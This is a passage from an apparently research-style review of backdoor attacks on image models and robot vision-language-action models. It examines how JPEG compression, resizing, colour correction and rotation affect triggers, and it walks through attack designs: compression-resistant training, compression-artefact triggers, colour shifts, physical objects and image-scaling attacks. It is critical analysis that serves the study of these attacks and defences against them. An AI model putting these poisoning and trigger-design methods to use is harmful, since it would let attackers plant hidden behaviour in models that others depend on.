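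The calculation for one block explains how JPEG can erase a ±3 checkerboard, but the trigger on CIFAR-10 was ±10. Its largest coefficient is about 66. At quality 50, dividing by 99 gives 0.66, which rounds to 1, so the pattern should survive. On a flat grey block, the decoded pattern would be uneven, but its average strength would still be about ten levels. At quality 85, where the divisor is 30, the block would also keep nearly all of that strength. Yet the measured ASR was below 1% at both settings.

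Doubling the trigger's strength to ±20 makes the mismatch larger. The coefficient is then about 131, more than four times the divisor at quality 85, yet the ASR was still only 0.64%. Even at quality 95, which should preserve the ±10 pattern well, compression cut the ASR by more than half.

Texture in the photograph can't account for all of this. At quality 50, it could erase the pattern from some blocks by contributing −17 or lower to the coefficient. At quality 85, it would have to contribute about −51, which should be rare at such a high frequency.

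The uneven shape of the decoded pattern might matter if the network trained on uncompressed images, because it would have learned a uniform checkerboard and then been given a distorted one. If the training images were also compressed, the network could have learned the distorted version. The paper does not describe its JPEG software, so the encoder may also have used a different table.

The results of another of the paper's defences are also hard to explain. It measures how much of the checkerboard each image contains and subtracts that amount. By its formula, this should remove a complete checkerboard exactly, whatever its strength, but the ASR on CIFAR-10 was still 50.04%, and it rose to 89.19% when the trigger was twice as strong. Some of the pattern could survive where pixels were already black or white, because the trigger can't push them past the limit and the defence then subtracts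 the wrong amount. It is unclear whether this is enough to explain an ASR of 50%.

The experiments are therefore good evidence that JPEG at quality 85 or below stopped this attack, but they are not good evidence that rounding in the 8×8 blocks was the reason. Measuring how much of the checkerboard remains in the decoded images would show whether compression erased it or changed it into a pattern the network did not recognise.

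## Attacks that build compression into their design

JPEG compression at quality 85 or below stopped the checkerboard attack. An attacker who expects compression can train the model so that a compressed trigger works as well as an intact one. Alternatively, the attacker can use the traces that compression leaves in an image as the trigger instead of adding a pattern, so that compressing the image changes the model's answer.

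### Training on compressed copies

Xue, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Compression-Resistant Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks*, took the first approach. They adapted a method that other researchers had developed to make ordinary classifiers more reliable on JPEG images. The attacker trains a normal model, then continues training with triggered images and compressed copies of them. For each pair, the attacker compares the numbers that the network's last layers compute, called features, and penalises any difference. The loss for one pair is

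loss = L(f(x'), y_t) + L(f(C(x')), y_t) + γD

Here x' is the triggered image, C(x') its compressed copy, y_t the target class and L the usual classification loss. The first two terms reward the model for assigning both versions to the target class. The third adds the distance D between their features, with a weight γ:

D = λ₁‖E₁(x') − E₁(C(x'))‖ + λ₂‖E₂(x') − E₂(C(x'))‖

E₁ and E₂ are the features from the last layer and the one before it, and λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each layer counts. The double bars stand for ordinary distance, the square root of the summed squared differences. If one image has the features (3, 1) and its copy has (0, 5), the distance is 5. Xue and colleagues chose late layers because early ones react more strongly to fine detail, which compression changes most.

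On CIFAR-10, the attack used 1,000 triggered images without compression and 3,000 copies compressed with JPEG, JPEG 2000 and WebP. JPEG 2000 separates an image into coarse and fine layers instead of 8×8 blocks, and WebP uses methods from a video format. The table compares the ASR of this attack with that of an ordinary attack for three triggers. The computed pattern is the same kind of trigger as the square on the face recogniser.

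| Trigger and training | No compression | JPEG | JPEG 2000 | WebP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, ordinary | 100% | 6.63% | 6.20% | 3.97% |
| Noise, with compressed copies | 99.03% | 98.77% | 97.69% | 98.93% |
| "TEST" logo, ordinary | 99.84% | 85.58% | 86.29% | 86.79% |
| "TEST" logo, with compressed copies | 99.30% | 99.39% | 98.69% | 98.42% |
| Computed pattern, ordinary | 100% | 54.73% | 79.78% | 75.38% |
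| Computed pattern, with compressed copies | 99.75% | 99.68% | 99.89% | 99.72% |

With the noise trigger, the attack cost about one point of clean accuracy, which was 83.41% instead of 84.36%.

In their abstract, Xue and colleagues report that compression reduces the attack success rate (ASR) of ordinary attacks to below 10%, while theirs stays above 97%. The figure for ordinary attacks holds only for the noise trigger on CIFAR-10. An ordinary attack with the logo kept an ASR of about 86%, presumably because letters are coarse enough to survive compression. On photographs of 100 people from the VGGFace dataset, ordinary attacks with the logo or the computed pattern kept an ASR of at least 95%, while those with the noise trigger had an ASR between 11% and 15%. Training on compressed copies raised the noise trigger's ASR to about 98% for JPEG 2000 and WebP, but only to 81.75% for JPEG.

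### Unfamiliar formats and lower quality

An attacker may not know which format a website uses. Xue and colleagues therefore tested whether a model trained with JPEG copies alone would still respond to noise-triggered images compressed with JPEG 2000 or WebP. On CIFAR-10, the ASR was 67.9% for JPEG 2000 and 72.4% for WebP. On the faces, it was 66.3% and 68.8%. These rates are far above those of the ordinary attack but about 30 points below those of a model trained on all three formats. Training on one format therefore helps the attack survive others, though about a third of the triggered images still fail.

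The main tests used JPEG at quality 50. On CIFAR-10, the ASR was almost as high as without compression at qualities above 30 and declined below that. On the faces, only the noise trigger performed poorly below quality 50. Xue and colleagues consider this tolerable because an attacker would not compress images so heavily. But they motivate the attack with images that undergo unknown compression on their way to the model, where the attacker does not choose the quality.

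The attacker must control training, as an outside trainer could, to add a term to the loss and read the network's internal features at every step. Someone who only supplies photographs can do neither. That person could still include compressed copies in the dataset, but Xue and colleagues do not report a run with the copies and without the extra term, so it is unclear how much of the effect would remain. Adding more copies raised the ASR under JPEG. With 1,000 uncompressed triggered images, it was 74.98% with 300 compressed copies and 95.02% with 600.

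### Compression as an accidental clue

Three quarters of the poisoned CIFAR-10 images were compressed copies, but Xue and colleagues do not describe compressing any clean images. If they compressed none, every compressed image in the training set had the label "dog", the target class. The network could then have learned to classify any compressed image as "dog", with or without the noise. Measuring accuracy on uncompressed clean images would not reveal this.

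The decline at low quality is some evidence against this explanation, since heavier compression leaves stronger traces. But those traces also look different from those at quality 50, so the decline doesn't rule out the explanation. Compressing test images without a trigger would settle the question.

Networks learn such clues even without an attacker. *Fake or JPEG?* (2024) examines detectors of AI-generated images trained on GenImage, a dataset that stores real photographs as JPEGs and generated images in PNG, a lossless format. A detector can partly tell the two apart by recognising JPEG compression. Compressing the generated images at the same quality as the photographs before training made the detectors much more robust to JPEG compression.

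The same mismatch can also distort a test of robustness. In *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026), one detector seemed to improve when all the images were heavily compressed as JPEGs. The real photographs had already been compressed once, so the added compression at first harmed them less.

### Saving a file as the trigger

Yang, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Everyone Can Attack*, deliberately used this accidental clue as a backdoor trigger. Their attacker compresses some of the training images, changes their labels to the target class and leaves the other images unchanged. The attacker doesn't need to design a square, logo or noise pattern. To activate the backdoor, the attacker compresses an image before submitting it.

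The model learns to recognise the traces that compression leaves in a picture. JPEG removes faint texture, creates small steps at the edges of its 8×8 blocks and smears fine colour detail. The exact changes depend on the photograph, so no two triggered images carry the same pattern, but the images share these features. The traces also cover the whole image, which Yang and colleagues give as a reason the attack is effective.

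This attacker needs access only to the data. The first two columns of results below show the attack success rate (ASR) when the attacker compressed 5% or 1% of the training images as JPEGs. The last two show the results when the format in use differed from the training format.

| Dataset | 5% poisoned | 1% poisoned | Trained on JPEG, used with WebP | Trained on WebP, used with JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
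| MNIST | 99% | 88% | 43% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 100% | 41% | 92% |
| GTSRB | 100% | 99% | 97% | 100% |
| CelebA | 100% | 100% | 42% | 86% |

Yang and colleagues attribute the difference between the last two columns to the strength of the traces. WebP preserves more of the image, so its traces are fainter and harder to learn, but a model that has learned them also responds to the stronger traces of JPEG. This matches the asymmetry that Lin and colleagues found with squares and overlays, where a trigger learned at low strength usually still worked at high strength.

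With about 50 poisoned images in the CIFAR-10 training set (0.1% of it), this trigger's attack success rate rose as the compression quality fell, and came close to 100% at quality 30. A clean-label version, in which the attacker compressed a tenth of the images in the target class and kept their labels, also came close to 100% at that quality.

The result on CelebA is possible even though its photographs are already JPEG files, because an image compressed twice can differ from one compressed once. An attacker can use a difference in how images were processed as the clue, even in a collection of JPEG files, provided that nobody later processes all the files the same way.

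### A backdoor that responds to JPEG in general

*Everyone Can Attack* mostly tested models on the same kind of compression they had been trained on. In *Conditional Backdoor Attack via JPEG Compression*, Duan, Hua and colleagues (2024) wanted a model that would respond to ordinary JPEG files of any quality. In their example, the model recognises a stop sign until someone compresses the photograph, and then classifies it as a "turn left" sign.

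Their attacker controls the whole of training and uses it to adjust the compression as well as the model. The loss for each training image is

loss = L(f(x), y) + L(f(J(x)), y_t)

J(x) is the image after simulated JPEG compression. The simulation follows the usual JPEG steps, with one table of divisors for brightness and another for colour. An ordinary encoder keeps these divisors fixed, but here the training algorithm adjusts them within set limits, along with the network's weights.

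Rounding makes this difficult because a small change to a divisor usually leaves the rounded number unchanged, which gives the algorithm no indication of which direction would lower the loss. When calculating how to adjust the tables, Duan and colleagues therefore replace rounding with a smooth curve that closely follows its steps.

On images from the simulation, the attack success rate (ASR) was 99.95% for MNIST, 99.98% for GTSRB and 100% for CelebA, and clean accuracy fell by less than a percentage point. Compressing clean test images with standard JPEG at qualities from 10 to 90 gave an ASR above 97.5% at quality 90 and above 99% at all the others.

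Adjusting the tables during training made the backdoor more reliable across JPEG qualities. With fixed tables for quality 90, a model trained on traffic signs still had an ASR of 99.99% on triggered images made the same way, but it responded much less reliably to JPEG files of other qualities. Duan and colleagues conclude that the full method teaches the model JPEG's behaviour, whereas fixed tables teach it specific artefacts. But a network receives only pixels and can't observe that behaviour, so it more likely learns what the many versions of compression damage produced by the changing tables have in common. Training on patches in different positions similarly makes a backdoor respond to a wider range of triggers.

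To show that only JPEG activates the backdoor, they also tried JPEG 2000, a reduced range of colours and added noise. None of these did. With each of them, the ASR was 9.84% on MNIST, 0.55% on GTSRB and 28.08% on CelebA, presumably the shares of images that the model assigns to the target class anyway. The identical rates suggest that the disturbances barely affected the model's predictions, so stronger versions would have made a harder test.

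Established defences struggled with both artefact attacks. Neural Cleanse tries to reconstruct a small, fixed trigger pattern, which these attacks don't have. STRIP overlays other pictures on an image to see whether the model's answer persists, but Yang and colleagues explain that this also breaks up the compression traces. Compressing some clean images and checking whether the model's answers change is much simpler and should work better. Based on Duan and colleagues' own figures, a backdoored model would assign nearly all of the compressed images to the target class.

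### When everyone's images are compressed

People run the same check by accident whenever they use JPEG files. If a customer tested the JPEG-conditioned traffic-sign model on ordinary JPEG photographs, it would assign more than 99% of them to one class at most quality settings. Since fewer than 1% of the test signs appear to belong to that class, accuracy would be below 2%, and the customer would reject the model. If the customer tested it on uncompressed images but later ran it on uploads from a website that re-encodes every image, it would fail on the first day of use.

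Duan and colleagues argue that the universal use of JPEG increases the threat, because nobody has to place a trigger. Such an attack may suit a saboteur who wants a system to fail for everyone, but it doesn't suit an attacker who wants one chosen photograph misclassified while the system keeps working for other people.

The JPEG-conditioned attack uses compression itself as the trigger, which changes the meaning of its robustness results. Under JPEG compression, the ASR of three attacks with faint triggers fell on GTSRB and CelebA, while that of the JPEG-conditioned attack barely changed. Compression reapplies its trigger to images that already have it and adds the trigger to clean ones. Compressing all inputs would therefore not stop the attack, but it would make the model useless and so reveal the backdoor.

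Duan and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary users may activate the backdoor and offer two remedies. The first is to vary the divisors over a wider range during training, which makes the model less responsive to standard JPEG files. But even with the widest range they report, the average ASR on ordinary compressed images was 82.03%, far too high to go unnoticed. The second, which they report works, is a backdoor that needs both a secret trigger and JPEG compression. This would prevent accidental activations, but the secret trigger would have to survive the compression, which is the problem Xue and colleagues set out to solve.

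When Duan and colleagues instead narrowed the range from below, by raising the smallest permitted divisor, the average ASR on ordinary JPEG files fell to 33% or less. It fell to about the same level when they recompressed the attack's own triggered images. A trigger made of JPEG-like damage can therefore fail under JPEG compression if the model has learned too narrow a range of that damage.

Compressing every image before training weakens the attack in *Everyone Can Attack*. Suppose the attacker compresses and relabels 2,500 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, and the company that collects the dataset then saves all 50,000 as JPEGs. The 47,500 clean images, which are correctly labelled, now carry compression traces too. Compression no longer predicts the target class, so the network can use at most the slight difference between images compressed once and images compressed twice. If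 that difference is too faint to learn, the relabelled images are just labelling errors.

Li and colleagues tested this objection in their 2026 study of lossy compression. They passed clean and poisoned images through the same codec, a program that compresses and decompresses images, and measured the attack success rate (ASR) of both artefact attacks.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
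| *Everyone Can Attack* | 23.20% | 30.84% |
| JPEG-conditioned backdoor | 27.10% | 28.62% |

Yang and colleagues had reported success rates of 100% on both datasets for the first attack, and Duan and colleagues had reported the same rate on CelebA for the second. The CelebA figures may mean that almost none of the backdoor's effect was left, because the rate in Duan and colleagues' experiments was already 28.08% when the backdoor did not respond. This comparison assumes that the target class and counting method were the same. On CIFAR-10, where an ineffective trigger gives at most 10%, both attacks seem to have kept a weak effect. A remaining difference between images compressed once and twice could explain this effect.

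The test is less fair to the JPEG-conditioned backdoor than to the other attack, because Li and colleagues ran it with a fixed JPEG step instead of adjusting the tables and the model together. They say the result does not describe the attack under its original conditions, and Duan and colleagues had already found that fixed tables weaken it. An attacker who controls training could also avoid the loss of contrast in the dataset by keeping the clean training images uncompressed, but would still face many false activations once the model is in use.

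Compression can therefore still break an attack that uses it. Both artefact attacks depend on other people's images not receiving the same treatment as the attacker's, and neither attacker controls that after handing over the images or the model. The attack by Xue and colleagues can work when every image is compressed, provided that its model learned the added pattern and not the compression of the copies.

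## Triggers made of colour shifts, rotations or whole objects

JPEG compression can damage a trigger made of fine texture. An attacker could instead use a feature that preprocessing has to preserve, such as an image's overall colour, the angle of an object, or an object that the network recognises. A defender who removed such a feature might make ordinary images harder to classify.

### A uniform shift in colour

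Jiang, Li and colleagues, in *Color Backdoor* (2023), add the same three numbers to the colour values of every pixel:

p' = p + t

Here p holds a pixel's three colour values, and t is the trigger, which is the same for every pixel and every image. If those values are red, green and blue, t = (12, 4, −8) would give a photograph a slightly warm tint.

Every crop of a triggered image contains this trigger, which has no position, edges or texture of its own. Resizing averages neighbouring pixels, and if all of them are 10 levels brighter, so is their average. In JPEG, brightening a block by 10 levels adds 80 to F(0, 0), the coefficient for the block's average brightness, and leaves the other 63 coefficients unchanged. The sample table's divisor for F(0, 0) is about 8 at quality 75, so rounding changes the block's average by at most half a level.

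The argument is only approximate. Pixels that are nearly black or white can't shift by the full amount. The main experiments also shift colours in LUV, a system that separates lightness from colour, where the same shift changes red, green and blue by slightly different amounts in different pixels.

Colour correction should do more damage. Subtracting each image's own average colour removes a uniform shift completely, because the shift raises the average by the same amount as the pixels. Automatic white balance does something similar but less exactly. Converting to greyscale removes the tint but keeps any change in brightness. Ordinary normalisation subtracts the same fixed average from every image, so it leaves the trigger in place. The main experiments include none of these corrections.

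In Jiang and colleagues' study, the attacker only supplies data and doesn't know the victim's network. The attacker briefly trains a substitute network and searches for the colour shift that gives the poisoned images the lowest loss, with a penalty for shifts that change the images too much. Jiang and colleagues poisoned 5% of the CIFAR-10 training images and then tested three defences that alter the test images. ShrinkPad shrank them by two pixels, and JPEG compressed them at quality 75. DeepSweep first retrained the model for five passes on altered images, then altered the test images.

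The table shows the attack success rate (ASR). Refool adds a fake reflection, as if someone had taken the photograph through glass. Input-Aware generates a different pattern for each image. The L0 and L2 attacks both use faint patterns, but L0 limits the number of changed pixels, while L2 limits the pattern's total strength.

| Attack | No defence | DeepSweep | ShrinkPad | JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
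| BadNets patch | 99.98% | 54.64% | 75.20% | 41.56% |
| Blended overlay | 96.03% | 53.20% | 17.25% | 16.72% |
| Input-Aware | 98.79% | 42.04% | 32.69% | 49.72% |
| WaNet | 96.14% | 45.66% | 57.13% | 13.05% |
| Refool | 92.47% | 86.37% | 93.51% | 44.57% |
| L0 pattern | 77.63% | 19.89% | 43.30% | 35.06% |
| L2 pattern | 99.86% | 15.73% | 12.21% | 9.23% |
| Instagram filter | 99.14% | 85.56% | 92.57% | 23.16% |
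| Colour shift | 97.55% | 87.64% | 93.61% | 96.89% |

The colour shift's main advantage is under JPEG, where no other attack reached 50% success. Under the other two defences, the reflection and the photo filter did about as well. All three triggers cover the whole image, which helps explain why shrinking and moving the picture hardly affects them. JPEG also lowered the colour-backdoored model's accuracy on clean images from 89.77% to 81.78%.

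The filter's failure under JPEG is surprising, since photo filters also change colours across the whole image. Jiang and colleagues attribute the difference to their search, which they describe as guided by robustness. But the search minimises the loss on unprocessed images, with no term for compression or resizing. The filter may instead depend partly on contrast or texture that JPEG changes. Testing a randomly chosen colour shift under JPEG would help separate the two explanations. Without any defence, random shifts had an ASR of 92.02% on CIFAR-10 and 87.09% on ImageNet, so the search isn't essential to the attack.

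They also tried two defences aimed at colour. The first adds a random colour shift to each incoming image. Over 50 runs, the ASR sometimes dropped sharply, sometimes stayed high and sometimes rose. The defence worked only when the random shift was roughly opposite to the trigger's colour shift and cancelled it. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't choose that direction.

The second defence varies hue and saturation by up to 30% during training. This lowered the LUV trigger's ASR from 97.55% to 91.09% on CIFAR-10 and from 96.27% to 88.32% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. A trigger in HSV, a colour system built on hue and saturation, had the lowest ASR, at 81.62% and 80.43%, which is unsurprising because the defence randomises two of the three values that this trigger shifts.

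### A fixed angle as the trigger

In experiments by Li, Zhai and colleagues, flipping and shrinking images disabled the small patches by moving them. *BATT* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses such movements as triggers. One version of the attack rotates the image 16° counterclockwise, and the other shifts it six pixels to the right.

The attacker rotates 5% of the training images by 16° and gives them the target label. The attacker rotates the rest by random angles of up to 10° in either direction and leaves their labels unchanged. From this second group, the network learns to ignore small rotations, so the backdoor responds to fewer versions of its trigger. Randomly transforming the poisoned patches had the opposite effect. The attacker doesn't need to control training but must be able to alter the whole dataset, which someone who contributes a few dozen photographs can't do.

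With ResNet-18, the 16° rotation trigger had an attack success rate (ASR) of 99.70% on CIFAR-10 and 99.97% on German traffic signs. Clean accuracy fell by about two percentage points on CIFAR-10 and barely changed on the traffic signs. When Xu and colleagues tested other angles, the ASR fell significantly, although some angles near 16° still activated the backdoor fairly often.

A small camera test suggests that the network learned the tilt itself, not the blank corners that rotating a stored image usually leaves. Xu and colleagues photographed real traffic signs with a phone held at different angles, which leaves no blank corners. The model assigned all the photographs taken at the trigger angle to the target class, "speed limit 30", and classified those at other angles correctly. They don't report how many photographs they took.

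*BATT* doesn't test JPEG compression or resizing, but geometry suggests their likely effects. Compression and resizing that keeps the image's proportions leave a sign's angle unchanged, but squashing a wide photograph into a square changes it. For a 1920×1080 photograph, this changes a post's tilt from 16° to about 9° and a horizontal edge's tilt from 16° to about 27°. The sign is then skewed as well as rotated, so it no longer matches the training images.

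Mirroring should also disable the rotation, because it turns a counterclockwise tilt into a clockwise one. But it would cause errors on traffic signs, since a mirrored "keep right" sign looks like "keep left". A program that straightens its input, as face recognisers often do, would remove the trigger without causing those errors. A detector that crops tightly around each sign would undo the six-pixel shift.

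### A target-class picture hidden in faint detail

A trigger can use features that the classifier needs and still have no coarse detail. In *M-to-N Backdoor Paradigm* (Hou, Hua and colleagues, 2022), the trigger is a greyscale picture from the target class. A specially trained network hides it in another photo, so a photo of a stop sign might contain an invisible speed limit sign. The attack is called M-to-N because it can use M different triggers for each of N target classes.

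The hidden picture is very faint. With four target classes on CIFAR-10, the reported image quality corresponds to a typical change of about 1.5 brightness levels per pixel. The same calculation gives about eight levels, averaged over the whole image, for One-to-N, an earlier attack that changes a small square in the bottom right corner.

Hou and colleagues compared the attacks on CIFAR-10. The M-to-N column below shows the version with one trigger and one target class, and the version with four target classes gave similar results. One-to-N also had four targets, which partly explains why it started from a lower ASR.

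| Processing | Input-Aware | WaNet | One-to-N | M-to-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.32% | 99.86% | 87.35% | 99.76% |
| Flipping | 74.26% | 76.29% | 57.87% | 97.18% |
| Random rotation | 75.71% | 17.17% | 51.68% | 95.30% |
| Shrinking and padding | 78.60% | 99.69% | 12.91% | 93.98% |
| Cropping and resizing | 81.65% | 99.01% | 87.62% | 96.51% |
| Gaussian noise | 70.57% | 12.22% | 80.63% | 85.00% |
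| JPEG, quality 75 | 1.67% | 0.55% | 68.33% | 47.37% |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 1.80% | 0.48% | 57.71% | 44.77% |

The hidden picture's ASR stayed above 93% when the image was flipped, rotated, shrunk or cropped. A classifier has to recognise a speed limit sign in many positions, and it can presumably do the same with a faint copy of one. But JPEG compression cut the ASR by more than half, and the cruder One-to-N square did better. Hou and colleagues attribute this to their subtle changes containing more high-frequency information.

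This result suggests that meaningful content helps a trigger survive preprocessing that moves the image, but the content must also be coarse enough to survive compression. The colour shift has both properties. A picture of a speed limit sign has little protection from JPEG if it changes the brightness by only one or two levels.

*M-to-N Backdoor Paradigm* also has a summary table that labels an attack's robustness as strong if its ASR stays above 50%. The table leaves out JPEG, the only type of processing here under which the paper's own attack would miss that threshold.

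A comparison with Jiang and colleagues' figures shows that the results depend heavily on the set-up. WaNet fails under JPEG in both studies. Its ASR was 13.05% in one and 0.55% in the other, but the first figure apparently includes target-class images, so it would be about 10% even if the trigger had no effect. The results differ more for Input-Aware at JPEG quality 75, with ASRs of 49.72% and 1.67%, and for WaNet under shrinking, with 57.13% and 99.69%. Hou and colleagues don't give the strength of most of the operations they name, so different amounts of shrinking could explain the WaNet difference. The Input-Aware difference must have another cause, because both studies used the same JPEG quality.

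### Objects in front of the camera

An everyday object can serve as a trigger that is both coarse and meaningful. For *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, Wenger and colleagues photographed ten volunteers with each of seven objects. These were sunglasses, a bandana, coloured dot stickers, white tape, earrings and two temporary face tattoos. They gave the target label to photographs of people wearing the object, so they didn't need to edit the images digitally.

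One study used objects as triggers and trained three face recognisers with a quarter of the training images poisoned. On VGG16, every object except the earrings had an attack success rate of at least 98%. Without a trigger, the rate was 10%, as expected with ten people in the dataset.

The earrings reached only 69% because of their position. Moving triggers on or off the face changed the ASR on VGG16 as follows.

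| Trigger | On the face | Off the face |
|---|---|---|
| Earrings | 99% | 69% |
| Bandana | 98% | 72% |
| Sunglasses | 99% | 81% |

The tattoos were about as small as the earrings but worked well, so size was probably not the problem. Maps of the most influential image regions showed that the models relied mostly on the face, even in images with earrings. A physical trigger therefore works better in a region the classifier already relies on. Pasquini and Böhme's printed square worked well beside the face, but other researchers had computed its pattern for that particular network.

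Wenger and colleagues blurred, compressed or added noise to the test photographs to imitate a poor camera or a slow connection, and left the training images unchanged. The sunglasses and bandana remained highly effective under some distortions that noticeably reduced the models' accuracy. For some of the smaller objects, the ASR and accuracy fell roughly together. A defender who blurred photographs enough to hide a tattoo would therefore also lose the ability to recognise people.

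Wenger and colleagues' training method helped the attacker because the networks learned the trigger objects in many positions. All the training photographs, including the poisoned ones, were flipped, rotated by up to 30° and shifted by up to a tenth of their width or height. It also helped that the test photographs showed the same ten people as the training photographs and came from the same phone.

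None of the distortion tests varied the distance to the camera. Moving farther away would shrink the object and the face together. Abbasi and colleagues describe physical triggers as highly successful under many conditions but sensitive to placement, viewpoint and image quality. Lin and colleagues' stickers failed when they appeared smaller than the training trigger, which suggests that distance would matter especially for small objects.

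There is less evidence from outside face recognition. In a small test with nine object classes, Wenger and colleagues used a yellow smiley sticker as the trigger. The attack success rate and the clean accuracy both exceeded 90% once they poisoned a tenth of the images. They tested blur and compression only on the face recognisers.

An attacker may not need photographs of the real object for training. Models trained on digitally inserted sunglasses or bandanas responded about as often to people wearing real ones. Chen and colleagues, however, needed real photographs to make their glasses trigger work. Differences in the objects, the networks or the share of poisoned images could explain this, but neither study isolates the cause.

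### A blue mug and a robot

The most recent evidence on object triggers comes from *Inject Once Survive Later*, in which Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in vision-language-action models. These models control robots, producing movements from camera images and a written instruction. The attacker trains the model on demonstrations in which a particular object, such as a blue mug, appears in the scene and the robot moves wrongly. The attack has no target class because these models are not classifiers.

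Attack success here measures how much the trigger stops the robot from completing its task:

ASR = (1 − s₁/c₁) × s₀/c₀, with a maximum of 100%

The backdoored model's success rate is s₁ with the mug present and s₀ without it, and c₁ and c₀ are the corresponding rates for a normal model. On one set of simulated tasks, the backdoored model succeeded 2.0% of the time with the mug and 95.6% without it, compared with 96.2% and 96.9%, respectively, for the normal model. This gives an attack success rate (ASR) of 96.6%.

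Zhou and colleagues then compressed the camera images. Across four sets of simulated tasks, the attack success rate fell from 95.3% to 92.3% at JPEG quality 60 and to 87.5% at quality 20. With the strongest noise they added, the rate was 91.5%.

Part of the fall under JPEG comes from the formula, whose second factor lowers the attack's score when the robot does worse without the mug. Compression reduced the robot's success rate without the mug from 95.0% to 90.8%. If the normal model's scores come from uncompressed images, the backdoored robot must have completed about 7% of its tasks with the mug at quality 20, up from about 3% without compression, so the mug lost very little of its effect.

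Zhou and colleagues suggest that the backdoor relies on semantic features, meaning that the model recognises a mug instead of a fine pattern. Elsewhere they attribute the backdoor's robustness to the choice of which parts of the model to alter. That choice explains why the backdoor survives further training on clean data, but it explains less convincingly why the backdoor survives JPEG compression, which changes the input and not the model. They did not test compression on images with a fine-grained trigger, so the experiment can't show how much of the robustness comes from using an object.

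The compression tests took place in simulation. On a real robot arm, the attack success rate averaged 79.8%, but even the normal model completed only 29.3% of its tasks, which makes that figure less certain.

### Visible triggers and accidental activation

A trigger strong enough to survive preprocessing is often strong enough for a person to see. *Versatile Backdoor Attack with Visible, Semantic, Sample-Specific, and Compatible Triggers* (2023) argues that attackers should accept this and choose objects that fit the scene. For example, a guard will notice a bandana but has no reason to connect it with the face recogniser. The colour backdoor relies on the same idea, since viewers can't tell that a photograph has been tinted without seeing the original.

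Jiang and colleagues found that large colour shifts make images less realistic and that networks have trouble learning small ones. They say the trigger survives colour augmentation because triggered and original images have extremely different colour styles. That explanation is in some tension with their claim that the change is hard to notice.

A natural-looking trigger can also appear in an image without an attacker putting it there. *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation* (2024) measures two kinds of unintended activation for attacks meant to work on only one class, the source class. The false positive rate is how often source-class images activate the backdoor when they contain an object that only resembles the trigger. The suspicion rate is how often the model assigns images from other classes to the target class when they contain the real trigger.

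| Trigger | ASR | Clean accuracy | False positive rate | Suspicion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake beard, ordinary training objective | 98.7% | 99.9% | 50.8% | 12.5% |
| Sunglasses, with an added "repel" term | 97.5% | 99.4% | 0.9% | 2.5% |

Objects that resembled the fake beard activated the backdoor about half the time, yet clean accuracy was 99.9%. An owner who tested the model only on ordinary photographs would therefore have missed the problem, as would an attacker who checked only the usual two measures.

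The repel term penalises the model for classifying images from other classes as the target when they carry the trigger. This should lower the suspicion rate. Its role in the low false positive rate is less clear, because the two rows also use different objects, and sunglasses may have fewer lookalikes in the test. The paper acknowledges that an attacker can't anticipate every object that might resemble the trigger.

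There is only indirect evidence on whether the other triggers in this section can be activated by accident. Some angles close to 16° activated the rotation backdoor, so a sign bent by the wind or photographed with a tilted phone could activate it too. Evening light could tint a photograph much as the colour trigger does. On traffic signs, poisoning 10% of the images with the colour shift lowered clean accuracy from 93.33% to 87.60%, but poisoning 5% left it unchanged. One possible cause of the drop is that ordinary tints activated the backdoor. Counting how many of the misclassified clean signs were assigned to the target class would test this.

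## Triggers that appear only after resizing

Resizing usually damages a trigger, but it can also make one appear. An attacker can alter a large photograph so that it looks ordinary at full size but shows a trigger once software shrinks it for the network. *Seeing is Not Believing* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2019) presented this technique, the image-scaling attack, as a way to give a classifier a different picture from the one a person sees.

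### Pixels that count and pixels that don't

Suppose a program shrinks a row of eight pixels, each with a brightness of 100, to two pixels. Nearest-neighbour scaling copies one pixel from each group of four, in this case the third, and ignores the other three. Averaging takes the mean of all four. Before the row is shrunk, an attacker raises its third pixel to 220.

| Row | Nearest neighbour | Averaging |
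|---|---|---|
| 100, 100, 100, 100, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 100, 100 | 100, 100 |
| 100, 100, 220, 100, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 220, 100 | 130, 100 |

Nearest-neighbour scaling keeps the full change of 120 levels, while averaging keeps a quarter of it. To make the average 220 by changing one pixel, the attacker would have to raise that pixel to 580, which is above the maximum of 255. The attacker therefore has to brighten other pixels in the group too, which a person is more likely to notice.

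The imbalance is greater in two dimensions. When an image shrinks from 256 pixels wide to 32, each new pixel replaces an 8×8 block of old ones. Nearest-neighbour scaling uses only one of those 64 pixels, and plain bilinear scaling uses at most four. Many libraries offer an antialiasing option that makes the method use a wider area, so it behaves more like averaging.

Every resizing method combines the pixels inside a small window into one new pixel, then moves the window by a fixed step. *Adversarial Preprocessing* (Quiring, Klein and colleagues, 2020) traced the weakness to the width of the window and the length of the step. If the step is longer than the window is wide, the pixels in the gaps don't affect the result. In the paper's example, a bilinear method shrinks nine pixels to two and uses only three of the nine.

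They describe the attack as targeted aliasing. Aliasing happens when a program samples a fine pattern too sparsely, so the samples show a coarse pattern instead. If the attacker raises the third and seventh pixels in the row to 220, the large image contains a fine pattern that repeats every four pixels, but nearest-neighbour scaling turns it into an evenly bright area. JPEG compression discards much of an image's high-frequency detail, whereas resizing that samples too sparsely can turn it into broad, low-frequency shapes that a network easily learns.

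### The smallest change that hides a picture

The literature states the attacker's task as an optimisation problem:

minimise ‖Δ‖² subject to |scale(S + Δ) − T| ≤ ε at every pixel

Here S is the large photograph, Δ is the change to it, and T is the small picture the attacker wants the network to receive. ‖Δ‖² is the sum of the squared pixel changes, and ε is the largest error the attacker accepts in any pixel of the small picture. Every pixel of the altered photograph must also stay between 0 and 255.

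In the eight-pixel example, T is the pair 220, 100, and the resized image must match it exactly. With nearest-neighbour scaling, the smallest change that achieves this is 120 levels in one pixel, so ‖Δ‖² is 14,400. With averaging, the smallest change is 120 levels in each of four pixels, so ‖Δ‖² is 57,600. For an 8×8 block, ‖Δ‖² is 64 times as large with averaging as with nearest-neighbour scaling.

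To solve the problem, the attacker needs to know only the resizing method and its output size, not the classifier or its training data. T can be any picture, including one with a trigger in it.

### Hiding a black square

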